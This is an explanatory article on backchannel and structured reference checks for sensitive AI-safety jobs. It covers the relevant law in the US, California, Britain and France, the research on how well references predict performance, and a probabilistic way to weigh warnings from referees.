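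A nonprofit with 20 employees is too small to hold hearings, but it can do a simpler version in an afternoon. The manager tells Reyes what the concern is and listens to her answer, and a board member who made none of the reference calls reviews both before anyone turns her down. The concern may identify its source, however. If only Okafor and two others knew about the unpublished results, Reyes will have a good idea who talked. The manager should warn Okafor of this before he answers, even though the warning may make him say less.

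### The law on collecting references

In the United States, the rules depend heavily on who makes the call. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers agencies that compile reports on people, including reports on their character for employers. The act does not apply when one employer contacts another for a reference, because no reporting agency takes part, as the compliance publisher J. J. Keller explains. It therefore doesn't cover the manager's own call to Okafor.

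The answer changes if the nonprofit pays a firm to call him. In a 1999 letter, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff concluded that when agencies telephoned two to five references per applicant and asked about past work, these checks were "investigative consumer reports" under the act. The employer must then tell the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain such a report and, according to FTC guidance, get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a full copy. The lawyer who requested the opinion had clients who worried that former employers would give less honest references if applicants could read the referees' names and comments. The staff recognized the concern but thought the act's wording was clear. Their letter does not bind the Commission.

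A lawsuit against LinkedIn tested whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers a tool for finding backchannel referees. Tracee Sweet had heard that she would get a job in hospitality, but the company changed its mind after checking some references. She and three others blamed a LinkedIn feature that showed paying users which people in their network might have worked at the same company as a candidate at the same time. LinkedIn did not tell candidates when someone ran such a search. In *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation*, federal magistrate judge Grewal (2015) dismissed the claim, partly because members had given LinkedIn their work histories to publish. The case was about LinkedIn's search results, so the judge did not have to decide whether Sweet's prospective employer had treated her fairly.

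California, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters, goes further with its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA). The law firm Seyfarth's handbook *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) points out that the federal rules on investigative reports cover information from personal interviews, whereas ICRAA covers information about someone's character or reputation from any source. Under *Civil Code section 1786.2*, an agency is anyone who collects such information for a fee to supply reports to others. A headhunter paid to call people about Reyes may well qualify, but a friend who does it as a favor does not.

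Under *Civil Code section 1786.16*, an employer must get the candidate's written authorization before ordering a report. The employer must also first give the candidate a separate document that names the agency and describes the investigation. The candidate can tick a box to receive a copy of the report, which the employer must send within three business days of getting it. An employer that breaks these rules may owe $10,000 for each violation, or the candidate's actual losses if they are higher.

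A manager's own reference calls are exempt because *Civil Code section 1786.55* leaves existing law in place for employers who check references without an agency. Public records are an exception. If the nonprofit looks up Reyes's arrests or lawsuits itself, *Civil Code section 1786.53* requires it to share what it finds with her.

As a result, California requires more care from a paid agency than from a manager who makes the calls personally. According to the text on FindLaw, an agency that hears something damaging from an acquaintance of Reyes's may not report it unless it has taken reasonable steps to confirm it with someone who knows of it independently, or the acquaintance is the best possible source. A manager who hears the same thing from Okafor has no such duty under ICRAA. Under Civil Code section 1786.40, an insurer that turns down an applicant for home insurance because of what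 a private informant said about their reputation must disclose the substance on request. The section contains no matching duty toward job applicants.

### Does ICRAA get in the way of catching spies?

Tom Lyons, a former CIA employee whose organization helps companies resist economic espionage, thinks ICRAA, a California law, does real harm and wants Congress to override it. In *Stealth Stealing*, written testimony to the US Senate, Lyons (2026) argued that companies need to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, and that nobody should have to share a counterintelligence assessment with its subject. Just Security takes up the complaint but proposes a narrower override, which would apply only to the relevant procedural rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the other protections in place.

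A company can commission one of these assessments if the candidate agrees and can have a copy, so Lyons goes too far in saying that the law effectively prevents them. Most of the rules don't apply if the company's own staff do the assessments, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have hired people who know how to do them. The disclosure and consent rules also don't apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of misconduct.

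The complaint still has some merit, because a real agent could ask for the copy and learn which detail exposed them, and a small organization may have nobody on staff who can do this kind of research. But an honest researcher whom the agency has confused with someone else needs the copy to find the mistake. Lyons also says that researchers who join Chinese talent programs often don't know that the sponsor works for the government. Such a researcher would have an explanation worth hearing, but could give it only if someone told them what the concern was. Congress could borrow from the clearance system and let companies withhold sources and methods while telling the candidate the substance of the concern.

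### Britain and France

British rules also apply to the manager's own call. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, distinguishes between verifying and vetting. The ICO's *Verifying candidates* counts checking listed references as verification. An employer that makes its own inquiries of third parties is vetting. The ICO's *Pre-employment vetting of candidates* calls this "particularly intrusive" and says an employer should do it only under a legal duty or to meet a significant and particular risk that it can't address less intrusively. The ICO's examples of such risks include breaches of national security and the disclosure of trade secrets. Reyes's job would probably qualify and the fundraiser's would not. All this guidance is a draft, and the law firm Wiggin reported that the ICO planned to update its recruitment guidance later in 2026.

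The employer must tell candidates about the vetting, the reasons for it and, where possible, which outside sources it will use. If what a source says conflicts with what the candidate has said, the candidate should get a chance to explain. The ICO's *Data protection and recruitment* gives anyone who obtains information about a candidate from someone else at most a month to provide the required privacy details, so a call can rarely stay secret for good. Data protection law mainly covers recorded information, so it may not cover a call that nobody writes down, but then the nonprofit has no record to defend its decision with. The ICO also warns that misleading someone into giving information about a candidate is a crime, so a manager who pretends to be calling Okafor for a chat risks committing one.

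Okafor still has some protection, because if Reyes asks for her file, the employer does not have to show her a reference he gave in confidence. British law is therefore close to general consent, since she learns about the inquiry but not necessarily what he said.

The ICO nevertheless considers consent an unlikely legal basis for most of the hiring process, because candidates may feel that they must agree to stay in the running. Employers will usually have to show a legitimate interest that outweighs the candidate's interests, which is difficult if the candidate would not reasonably expect the call. A British employer can still ask Reyes to sign a notice, but the job must justify the check even if she signs.

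French law is stricter about timing. Under the Labor Code, employers must tell candidates beforehand how they will collect personal information about them, and may ask only about their ability to do the job. In a 2002 recommendation, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, accepted inquiries among a candidate's former managers and colleagues as long as the employer did not make them without the candidate's knowledge. If the nonprofit were hiring in Paris, the manager would have to tell Reyes before speaking to Okafor.

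### A model notice

The nonprofit could send the following notice to everyone it interviews for Reyes's job, and mention the calls in the job advertisement. In the United States, an employer that pays an outside firm to make the calls also needs the separate statutory forms.

> **Speaking to people who have worked with you**
>
> This job gives access to unreleased AI models and to information that could help someone cause serious harm. If you are a finalist, we will speak to the referees you name and to up to three other people who have worked with you. We may find them through our own contacts.
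>
> We will ask how you handle confidential information, how you treat colleagues and how you behave under pressure. We will not ask about your health, family, religion or politics.
>
> We will not contact anyone at your current employer unless you say that we may. You can name one other person for us to leave out without giving a reason, and more if you tell us briefly why. We will not hold this against you.
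>
> We will ask everyone we call to keep your application private, but we cannot guarantee that they will. We will not tell you who said what. If we hear something that could cost you the job, we will tell you the substance and consider your answer before we decide. You can ask for someone who made none of the calls to review a refusal.
>
> Only [names] will see our notes, and we will delete them by [date].
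>
> Please leave out: ____________________
>
> I have read this notice and agree to these calls.
>
> Signed: ____________________ Date: ____________

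## Asking referees questions whose answers predict something

Suppose Reyes has signed the notice and the hiring manager calls Okafor. The natural question is "Is she trustworthy?" Okafor likes Reyes and has never caught her in a lie, so he says yes, as he would about most people he has worked with.

Better questions might get more out of referees, but psychologists have studied reference checks surprisingly little. Hedricks, Rupayana and colleagues searched the main psychology database for the years 1900 to 2016 and found only five peer-reviewed empirical articles with "reference checks" or "reference checking" in the title (*Content of Qualitative Feedback Provided During Structured, Confidential Reference Checks*, 2018).

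### How well references predict performance

Psychologists judge a hiring method by its **predictive validity**, the correlation between candidates' scores on it and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction. In 1984 Hunter and Hunter averaged ten such correlations for reference checks and got 0.26. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) used the same figure to compare 19 hiring methods. References predicted performance better than years of experience (0.18) but much worse than structured interviews (0.51).

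A correlation of 0.26 means that if the nonprofit hires two applicants at random, the one with better references will perform better about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. References account for about 7 percent (0.26 squared) of the variance in performance.

Even a weak predictor can be worth a few phone calls. Schmidt and Hunter estimate that in managerial and professional jobs, someone who outperforms 84 percent of their colleagues produces about 48 percent more than average. If the nonprofit had only references to judge five applicants by, choosing the one with the best references would on average get it someone about 15 percent more productive than a random pick.

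By the time the manager calls Okafor, though, the nonprofit already has results from a work test and several interviews, and he may only confirm what they showed. Schmidt and Hunter calculated that adding references to a mental ability test would raise its validity from 0.51 to 0.57. They had no data on the correlation between references and ability, so they assumed it was zero. Lado (2012), in *Chequeos de Referencias, Habilidad Mental General y Experiencia*, later pooled nine such correlations and got an average of 0.06, or 0.25 after statistical corrections. With those figures, the gain from adding references falls from 0.06 to between 0.02 and 0.05.

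The 0.26 figure is more than 40 years old. Schmidt, Oh and Shaffer updated the comparison of hiring methods in 2016, but *Reference Checks* (Myers and Paul, 2020), a summary of the evidence for child welfare agencies, still cites the 1984 paper for the link between reference checks and job performance.

### The dispute over corrections

Other hiring methods have since lost much of their apparent validity because of a problem with the correction for range restriction. If an employer hires only people with glowing references, its employees will all have similar references. A researcher who studies them will then find little connection between references and performance, even if references would have separated good applicants from bad ones. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward to estimate what it would have been among all applicants.

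Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that earlier reviewers often corrected too much for the narrower range of test scores among people who had been hired. About 80 percent of the studies in these reviews tested people who already had the job, whom the employer had almost never chosen by the test in question, so the range of their scores had usually narrowed little. But reviewers took the size of the correction from the few studies that followed applicants, where the narrowing can be large, and applied it to every study.

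| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31, or 0.23 in studies from this century |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Reference check | 0.26 | Not included |

The new comparison leaves out reference checks, so it isn't evidence that they work better or worse than people thought. The objection also doesn't apply directly to the 0.26, because Schmidt and Hunter lacked the data to correct it for range restriction. Taken at face value, the table would put references above an unstructured interview, but ten old correlations are weak evidence for that ranking.

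Other estimates for references depend more on corrections. *Reference Reports* (Pajo, 1996), a New Zealand doctoral thesis, found an average validity of 0.15 before corrections and 0.32 after all of them. Because the corrections more than double the result, it seems safer to treat the higher figure as optimistic. The corrections may still be sound, and Sackett and colleagues did not examine Pajo's work.

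### Why an open conversation reveals so little

Most referees are too kind, and not only because candidates choose them. Lado cites studies in which referees wrote more positively when they knew the candidate could read the reference, which supports the model notice's promise of confidentiality. In an experiment by Pajo, people rated a teacher they knew only from a written sketch, and those who liked the teacher were more lenient, so liking someone can soften a rating even when there is no friendship to protect.

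Kindness makes candidates harder to compare because some referees are kinder than others. Referees also often disagree about the same person. In *Letters of recommendation*, Baxter, Brock and colleagues (1981) examined 80 letters about 40 applicants to graduate school. They compared letters by one writer about different people with letters by different writers about the same person. The letters did little to distinguish the applicants, and writers who described the same applicant did not agree. Differences in how well the writers knew the applicants probably did not explain this. An employer may learn more from such a letter about how the writer writes than about the applicant.

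*Letters of recommendation for the predoctoral internship* describes a similar problem. In the study, software that counts different kinds of words showed that writers spread praise and criticism so evenly across applicants that nobody could use them to tell the applicants apart. Such software can miss a revealing anecdote, but many letters don't contain one.

Schmidt and Hunter give a validity of 0.49 for peer ratings, in which coworkers assess one another for promotions and other decisions inside an organization. That is almost double the figure for references. Peer ratings have advantages the nonprofit can't copy, since they usually average several people's views and concern work in the same organization. Still, the gap suggests that former colleagues know more than employers usually learn from them.

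How long the referee knew the candidate also matters, as does how similar the jobs are. Lado cites research by Carroll and Nash in which references had no predictive value if the supervisor had known the employee for less than two months or in a different kind of job. Okafor's year with Reyes is long enough. His view of her as a researcher probably applies to her new job, but he may never have seen her handle anything as sensitive as a prompt that helps with a pathogen.

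### Asking everyone the same questions

A structured reference check asks every referee the same job-related questions and scores the answers the same way. Pajo found that highly structured references consistently predicted performance better than unstructured ones, mainly because they limited referees' leniency.

Taylor, Pajo and two coauthors tested a structured telephone reference check in 2004 on people in entry-level customer service jobs. According to Hedricks and colleagues, it predicted performance with a validity of 0.25, or 0.36 after corrections. Referees also distinguished between qualities, so the check captured more than whether they liked the candidate. But this is a single study, and customer service is very different from testing AI models.

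Hedricks and colleagues describe a web-based version. A candidate typically enters contact details for five referees, who each rate the candidate's past behavior on about 26 items using a seven-point scale, then list three strengths and three areas for improvement. Referees are promised confidentiality, and the employer usually gets a report within two days. In a 2013 study of this system, Hedricks, Robie and Oswald found acceptable agreement between referees. The ratings also predicted which employees would later lose their jobs, but not which would choose to leave.

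Hedricks works for SkillSurvey, a vendor of reference checks, as do two of the three coauthors on the 2018 paper. The results may still be right, but an independent team should replicate them before anyone relies on them heavily.

The 2018 paper also shows how hard it is to get criticism out of referees, even on a confidential form. It covers comments from 20,000 referees on 5,000 applicants. For 62 percent of the applicants, at least one referee used the box for areas of improvement to call something about them "great" or "excellent". Almost all of these referees also mentioned something they didn't praise this way. In one example, a referee describes great analyses and great presentations before adding that the written summaries could be better, which an employer who stopped at the first compliment would miss.

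Structure may also make references fairer. Lado cites older studies in which referees were more generous to people of their own sex or race. *Little cause for concern* (Fisher, Robie and colleagues, 2022) examined structured ratings of nearly a million applicants and found no meaningful gender bias. Here too, several authors are from SkillSurvey, and the result doesn't show whether bias affects what a manager hears in an informal chat with a friend.

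### Performance is not the same as trustworthiness

None of these studies tested whether references predict theft, leaks or other breaches of confidence, and no other study seems to have. The nearest result is the one about involuntary job loss. Some of those employees may have lost their jobs for misconduct, but others were presumably bad at the work. Myers and Paul found no meta-analysis linking reference checks to any outcome except performance.

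Such a study would be hard to do. If one in 200 new employees eventually leaked something serious, a study of 1,000 would include about five leakers, and some of them would never be caught.

Schmidt and Hunter report that integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty and related traits, predict stealing, sabotage and fighting at work. So some misconduct is predictable, at least in ordinary jobs, but this doesn't show that Okafor can predict it, or that a questionnaire would stop a trained agent who can guess the right answers.

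The nonprofit therefore has to reason by analogy. Sackett and colleagues conclude that methods that sample what people do in a job tend to predict performance better than measures of general traits. Asking a referee what Reyes did with a confidential draft is closer to sampling the job than asking whether she is trustworthy, which is a general trait. It is reasonable to expect the question about the draft to work better, although nobody has tested this for keeping secrets.

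### From the job to the questions

The Public Service Commission of Canada's *Structured reference checks*, a guide for federal managers, sets out a full procedure. The manager starts with the job's requirements and chooses the qualities that former colleagues can judge better than an interviewer can. For each quality, the manager lists the kinds of behavior to look for, usually up to four. Referees should normally have worked with the candidate for at least six months in the past five years. They get the questions in advance so they have time to remember examples.

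The Public Service Commission of Canada's *Tips for the Reference Checker* allows seven to ten minutes for each quality, so a call to Okafor about the three topics in the model notice should take about half an hour. Kaplan-Moss and Snyder might make several informal calls in that time, but the nonprofit is making only a few calls about one or two finalists.

For the part about confidential information, the manager could replace "Is she trustworthy?" with these four questions:

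> 1. What confidential material did she have access to when you worked together, and how much did you see of how she handled it?
> 2. Can you describe a time when someone wanted information she wasn't supposed to share? What did she do?
> 3. Can you describe a time when she wasn't sure whether she could share something? How did she decide?
> 4. Can you describe a time when she made a mistake with confidential material, or noticed that someone else had? What happened next?

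The first question shows whether Okafor knows anything relevant. If he doesn't, the manager should ask someone else. The second is about temptation and social pressure, and the third is about judgment when the rules are unclear. The fourth matters because the nonprofit can often limit the damage from a mistake if it finds out quickly.

The manager should tell Okafor to leave out confidential details. If he answers with "She was great, very careful," the manager should ask for a specific example. If he can't think of one, the manager should note that without treating it as a bad sign, because someone who handles secrets carefully may never do anything a referee would remember.

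These questions could also penalize a whistleblower. Okafor might say that Reyes once took confidential test results to a regulator because her employer was ignoring a danger. The Canadian guide tells managers not to ask about past safety complaints. The nonprofit should not score a report to a regulator as a leak just because the material was confidential.

### Scoring the answers

The manager takes notes as close to word for word as possible and rates nothing until the call is over. The Government of British Columbia's *Reference check template* also advises against asking referees for scores, whereas the web-based system has referees do the rating. For a handful of finalists, the British Columbia approach seems better, because Okafor doesn't know what the nonprofit's job requires and his idea of a four out of five may differ from another referee's. An employer that prefers a form could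 use a scale with more positive options than negative ones, which made raters less lenient in Pajo's experiment.

The Canadian guide uses a scale from 1 to 5, with an X for anything the referee had no chance to observe. The nonprofit could adapt it like this:

| Score | What the referee described |
|---|---|
| 1 | She knowingly passed on protected material without a good reason, or hid a mistake |
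| 3 | She followed the rules when it was easy to do so |
| 5 | She followed the rules under pressure or at some cost to herself |
| X | The referee never saw her handle confidential material |

An X means the referee has nothing to report, which is different from a low score. If the manager records a 1 or a 2 instead, candidates who have never worked with secrets will look untrustworthy.

The guide also suggests paying attention to hesitations and tone of voice. These can prompt a follow-up question, but they shouldn't affect the score. Okafor may pause because he is choosing his words in a second language, or because his child has just walked in.

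OPM's *Reference Checking*, a guide from the US government's personnel office, recommends at least three referees. If one referee's score has a validity of 0.20 and any two referees' scores correlate at 0.30, the average of three scores has a validity of about 0.27, and the average of five about 0.30. Averaging helps only if the referees describe what they saw themselves, since several people repeating the same story add little information.

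A second person at the nonprofit should score the notes separately before discussing them with the manager. Otherwise the manager's opinion of Reyes will probably influence both scores. Suppose Okafor says Reyes once left a colleague's confidential draft on a train and told the colleague within the hour. The manager gives Reyes a 4 for owning up, and the second person gives her a 2 for carelessness. Their scale doesn't cover an honest mistake, so they need to decide how much prompt reporting should count in this job, then score every finalist by the same rule.

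## Working out how much a good or bad word should count

Suppose the nonprofit's calls about Reyes turn up one bad answer, from a former labmate who says she is careless with other people's secrets. The manager may want to drop her at once, because the job involves prompts that could help someone make a pathogen. Whether that is sensible depends on how rare dangerous candidates are and how often people warn employers about harmless ones.

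### What one warning means

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 finalists for jobs like hers, ten would go on to commit a serious breach, such as leaking a dangerous prompt. Reference calls turn up a warning for half of those ten and for 5 percent of the other 990. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit a serious breach | 5 | 5 | 10 |
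| Would not | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Of the 55 candidates with a warning, 5 are real risks, or about 9 percent. The **base rate** of dangerous candidates, their share of the group before anyone makes a call, is 1 percent, so Reyes is about nine times as likely to be dangerous as the average finalist. She is still probably harmless, because harmless finalists are so numerous that even a low rate of false alarms produces most of the warnings.

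A clean check is weaker evidence than it seems. Five of the 945 candidates without a warning would commit a breach, so a clean check lowers the risk from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If only one finalist in 1,000 is dangerous, the same warning leaves Reyes with a risk of 1 percent. The assumption that warnings reveal half of the real risks may also be too optimistic, since most insiders seem to turn only after they are hired. If the calls reveal only two of the ten, about 4 percent of candidates with a warning are real risks.

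Some warnings also deserve more weight than others. Many harmless people could be called careless, but few have a colleague who saw them copy restricted files. Suppose reference calls turn up such an eyewitness account for one in five dangerous finalists and one in 500 harmless ones. Among 10 dangerous finalists and about 1,000 harmless ones, that is two people from each group, so a finalist with such a report has a 50 percent chance of being dangerous.

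In general, how much a comment should count depends on how many times more often people would say it about a dangerous candidate than about a harmless one. Statisticians call this the **likelihood ratio**. For the vague warning, it is 50 percent divided by 5 percent, or 10. The odds that Reyes is dangerous start at 1 to 99, and multiplying by 10 gives 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 percent, as before.

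### A second warning, or the first one again

If a second referee independently gives an equally informative warning, the odds go up tenfold again, to 100 to 99, a risk of about 50 percent. But if the second referee is only repeating the first one's story, and would have done so whether or not Reyes was dangerous, the risk stays at 9 percent. A manager who hears one story from three people and counts it as three independent warnings will put the risk at 91 percent.

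Often the manager can't be sure whether the second referee is repeating the first. If there is an even chance of that, the risk after both warnings is about 13 percent. Even a one-in-ten chance lowers it from 50 percent to 28 percent. The drop is large because two referees rarely give false warnings about the same person independently, so even a small chance of repetition makes it the likelier explanation for a second false warning.

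Two referees who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake. Both may take Reyes's bluntness for disloyalty, for example, or share a prejudice about where she comes from.

To find out how many warnings there really are, the manager can ask each referee, "Did you see this yourself? If not, who told you, and when? Have you talked to anyone about her recently?" The manager then follows each story back to someone who was there. Suppose four people criticize Reyes:

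| Who | What they report | How they know |
|---|---|---|
| A friend at another organization | She shared a colleague's unpublished results | The labmate said so |
| The labmate | The same | The colleague said so |
| Her former manager | The same | The colleague complained at the time |
| Okafor | She left a confidential draft on a train | He was in the room when she reported it |

The four reports have only two origins, because the first three all lead back to the colleague. The former manager's report adds evidence if that manager looked into the complaint, and very little otherwise. If a second person had watched Reyes send the results, the hiring manager could be more confident that she sent them, but there would still be only one incident.

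When a referee can't remember or won't say where they heard a story, it is safest to treat their report as a copy of the most similar one.

If a second, independent referee who was just as well placed to notice trouble has no concerns, the risk falls from 9 percent to about 5 percent.

### When the risk is high enough to refuse someone

Let L be the loss from refusing a good candidate and H the harm from hiring a bad one. If the chance that Reyes is dangerous is *p*, hiring her has an expected cost of *p* × H, and refusing her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × L. Refusing her is better when the first is larger, which works out to

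*p* > L / (L + H).

If a serious breach would be 20 times as bad as losing a good researcher, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 percent. One vague warning puts Reyes at 9 percent, so the nonprofit should apparently refuse her even though she is probably harmless. Refusing all 55 candidates with a warning would prevent five breaches, which would do 100L of harm, but lose about 50 good researchers, a harm of 50L.

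Employers who handle dangerous material should take this argument seriously, even though it is harsh. But its conclusion depends heavily on the numbers assumed. At a risk of 9 percent, refusal is the better choice only if H is more than about ten times L, and nobody can estimate the harm from a leaked prompt precisely enough to tell a ratio of 20 from a ratio of 8. If the base rate were one in 1,000, Reyes's risk would be well below the threshold for refusal even after the warning.

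H also depends on how much access the nonprofit gives her. Suppose it keeps the worst prompts in a store that takes two people to open, and this cuts the possible harm from 20L to 5L. The threshold rises to 17 percent, and the nonprofit can hire her. It can widen her access once it knows her better. This won't work for someone whose whole job is to look after model weights, but few jobs are like that.

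L includes only what the nonprofit loses. A harmless candidate who is refused also loses a job, and probably never learns why. If that loss is as large as the nonprofit's, counting it makes the threshold 2/22, or 9 percent, and the decision about Reyes is a toss-up. Her loss will be even greater if other employers hear the same story and turn her down too.

The harm from a bad word can go beyond one job. The sociologist Ronald Burt studied bankers who were the subject of negative gossip. According to *Objects of Positive and Negative Workplace Gossip*, they had trouble forming cooperative relationships with colleagues and left the organization sooner than others. Some may have earned their reputation. But if the gossip about a banker was false, the next employer could still take the early departure as confirmation.

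An employer that counts harm to outsiders as a reason to refuse Reyes should also count what she loses by being refused. Most of H falls on outsiders, since if she leaked a prompt that helped someone make a pathogen, the victims would mostly be strangers to the nonprofit. The employer therefore can't consistently claim that it has no duty to count a candidate's loss just because every hire disappoints the other applicants.

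Counting the candidate's loss matters most when there is a strong runner-up. The nonprofit then loses little by refusing Reyes, so L is small and almost any doubt seems to justify refusing her, but she loses just as much. The runner-up also carries some risk. If H is 20L and the runner-up's check is clean, that risk is 0.5 percent, and including it raises the threshold slightly, from 4.8 to 5.3 percent.

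The manager also doesn't have to decide based on the first warning alone. One more independent call could move the estimated risk to about 5 percent or about 50 percent, and half an hour on the phone is little effort compared with the harm of hiring the wrong person or rejecting a good one.

### What mutual friends add

That call will help only if it brings new information. A manager who shares many friends with Reyes might expect to know her better than a stranger would. Reyes also has a reason to behave well, since those friends would hear about it if she didn't. In *Bandwidth and Echo*, Burt contrasts the *bandwidth* hypothesis, that close-knit groups spread information better, with the *echo* hypothesis, that they mostly reinforce what their members already believe.

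In *Networks and Markets*, the book in which Burt's work appeared, Rauch and Hamilton attribute the echo to politeness. Suppose a manager mentions a slight doubt about a new acquaintance to trusted colleagues. To be agreeable, they tell stories that fit the doubt. The manager becomes more certain but has learned little. If the colleagues don't know the newcomer, the manager has to gather information independently and so forms a more accurate judgment.

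Burt had developed this argument with Knez in papers from 1995 and 1996, and tested it in three surveys of managers. In all three, managers were much more likely to say they distrusted a work contact they barely knew if that person was also connected to their close colleagues. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital* (2000), Burt adds that close-knit networks are as strongly associated with distrust and character assassination as with trust.

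However, these surveys recorded whom managers distrusted, not whether those people deserved it. Accurate news from mutual friends would also lead managers to trust good colleagues more and bad ones less, so stronger opinions in both directions fit either hypothesis.

Dekker's *Effects of Positions in Knowledge Networks on Trust* tested Burt's gossip argument on 55 people in five departments of a financial services firm. The data strongly supported it for trust in both people's abilities and their intentions. There was only weak and ambiguous support for the rival view that close-knit groups make people trustworthy by enforcing norms. But this was one small network, and Dekker too studied how much people trusted one another rather than whether they were right to.

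Mutual friends seem to matter most when people have little experience of each other. *Trust Beyond the Network* (Burt, 2022) covers about 46,000 working relationships among analysts and bankers. The more contacts two colleagues shared one year, the more likely one was to rate the other as good or outstanding the next. Among 1,233 relationships that had lasted for some time, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. The smaller sample may explain part of the difference, but an experiment in *Third-Party Effects* (2008) also found that people learn particularly from their own past experience when deciding whom to trust. A hiring manager who has never worked with Reyes has no such experience, and is probably more influenced by opinions echoed among mutual contacts.

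Mutual contacts can also soften a harsh judgment. Opper and Zou (2023) asked 384 Chinese managers about colleagues they found difficult after a major transgression. Managers put more trust in the colleagues with whom they shared more contacts. Opper and Zou suggest that these contacts supply other views of what happened. The effect was smaller for managers whose own networks were close-knit, which fits Burt's concern.

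The researcher Plotkin, quoted in an article from the John Templeton Foundation, is more optimistic about gossip, arguing that private gossip typically reaches a consensus that reflects how someone has behaved. But Plotkin limits this claim to everyday life, where people judge one another, and excludes one-sided settings such as hiring committees. Plotkin trusts those committees to stick to the facts, which is harder when the facts come from an unrecorded phone call.

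Good reputations can grow the same way. *Network Trust* (McEvily, Zaheer and Soda, 2021) describes an online trading platform where people can automatically copy another investor's trades. Users pay more attention to an investor's status and visibility than to financial performance, even though the platform publishes everyone's results. Referees may also praise a candidate because others do. In its notes on a talk by Burt, 100%Open advises being suspicious of extreme reputations for this reason.

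The hiring manager can guard against an echo by not mentioning any doubts until Okafor has given his own account. Asking "I've heard she can be careless, have you?" invites him to agree. The manager should also look for referees from separate parts of Reyes's life. Burt notes that contacts who are close to each other tend to have the same information, as do contacts who rely on the same third parties. A second labmate may therefore add less than someone from her previous job who has never met anyone in the lab.

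### Enthusiasm, friendship and rivalry

The same praise is stronger evidence from some referees than from others. Suppose one referee calls 90 percent of good researchers and 80 percent of mediocre ones "excellent". If the manager first thought Reyes was equally likely to be good or mediocre, this praise raises the chance that she is good to only 53 percent. A more reserved referee calls 30 percent of good researchers and 5 percent of mediocre ones "excellent". The same word from that referee raises the chance to 86 percent.

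A manager who doesn't know the referee can ask, "How many of the people you've worked with would you say that about?" The answer gives a rough baseline, though an effusive referee may exaggerate here too.

Conflicts of interest are harder to allow for, because the people who know a candidate best often have one. A grant applicant's labmate has probably seen the applicant's work up close, but may also gain prestige if the grant comes through. The hiring manager who wrote the EA Forum post *Some surprising hiring practices I follow* once worked for an organization that barred staff who were quitting or going on parental leave from helping to hire their replacements. Those staff might, for example, have favored people like themselves, but the hiring manager thought the rule "kind of crazy" because it shut out the person who knew most about the job.

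The author would rather find out how serious a conflict is and discount what the person says accordingly. This seems right in most cases. A biased report can still be more common for dangerous candidates than for harmless ones, so an employer who ignores it loses information. But a manager can only discount a conflict they know about, so it helps to ask every referee, "Are you friends? Have you ever competed for the same job or grant? Would you gain or lose anything if we hired her?" Even then, the manager may be too generous to a referee they like. If the conflict is severe, as with a former spouse or a rival finalist, and someone else saw the same work, asking that other person is simpler.

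Because friends are biased in a candidate's favor, their praise should count for less and their warnings for more. Suppose friends would warn the manager about only two of the ten dangerous finalists and only 1 percent of the harmless ones. A friend's warning would then put the risk at 17 percent, compared with 9 percent for an ordinary warning.

A rival's warning should be discounted. In the experiment in *Truth, Lies, and Gossip*, 320 people played games in which they decided whether to trust one another and could gossip about each other. Lies made up a sizable minority of the messages and were twice as common when the gossipers were competing. The lies had no discernible effect on how much people trusted each other in the games, so listeners may cope with some dishonesty. But if rivalry doubled the rate of false warnings in the finalist example from 5 to 10 percent, a warning would leave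 the risk at about 5 percent, which is the refusal threshold.

Rivalry is common in AI safety, where people apply to the same few employers and funders. People also talk about candidates for reasons other than friendship and rivalry. *Reputation on the Line* (2025), a study of high-risk work, notes that researchers know very little about what motivates third parties to share information.

They know just as little about why some referees decline to comment. A reader of the EA Forum post pointed out that a dismissal may be followed by a non-disparagement agreement. A referee bound by one may have to turn down the call and be unable to explain why. If Okafor says he would rather not discuss Reyes, the manager should call someone else and not count his silence as a warning.

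## Vouching for someone, or declining to

The call is harder for Okafor than for the manager because he doesn't want to let down either the manager or Reyes. He can vouch for Reyes, describe what he saw without recommending her, or decline to talk.

### What gives a vouch weight

A vouch is useful to the manager only if Okafor would have refused to vouch for a worse candidate. So he must have seen enough of Reyes to tell the difference and have something to lose if he is wrong.

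Suppose Okafor gains *b* if Reyes gets the job, because she will be grateful and he will have a friend at the nonprofit. He loses *s* if she turns out badly and the manager blames him. If he puts the chance of that at *p*, vouching is worth it to him when

*p* < *b* / *s*.

If *s* is 20 times *b*, the manager can infer from his vouch that he thinks the risk is below 5 percent. If *s* is only twice *b*, he would vouch for her even if he thought the risk was 40 percent. Few people do this calculation, but most are more careful about a recommendation that someone will remember.

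For a job like Reyes's, the stake is smaller than it looks. If she leaks something in five years, the manager may have left, and everyone else may have forgotten who recommended her. A bigger stake wouldn't help if Okafor had never seen her handle a secret, because he would only be guessing at *p*.

Someone who vouches for a candidate should also say which qualities he is vouching for. "She's great" could mean that she is good company, that she does good research, or that she can be trusted with a prompt that helps someone make a pathogen. A manager who badly wants to fill the job may assume it means all three.

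### When the referrer's own pay is at stake

Few employers penalize referrers for bad recommendations, but some garment factories in Bangladesh seem to. *Why do Firms Hire using Referrals?* (Heath, 2012) draws on a 2009 survey of nearly 1,000 garment workers near Dhaka. About a third had found their current job through a referral, usually from a relative. Heath counted a worker as referred if they had heard about the job from someone working at the factory, so not all of these referrals involved vouching.

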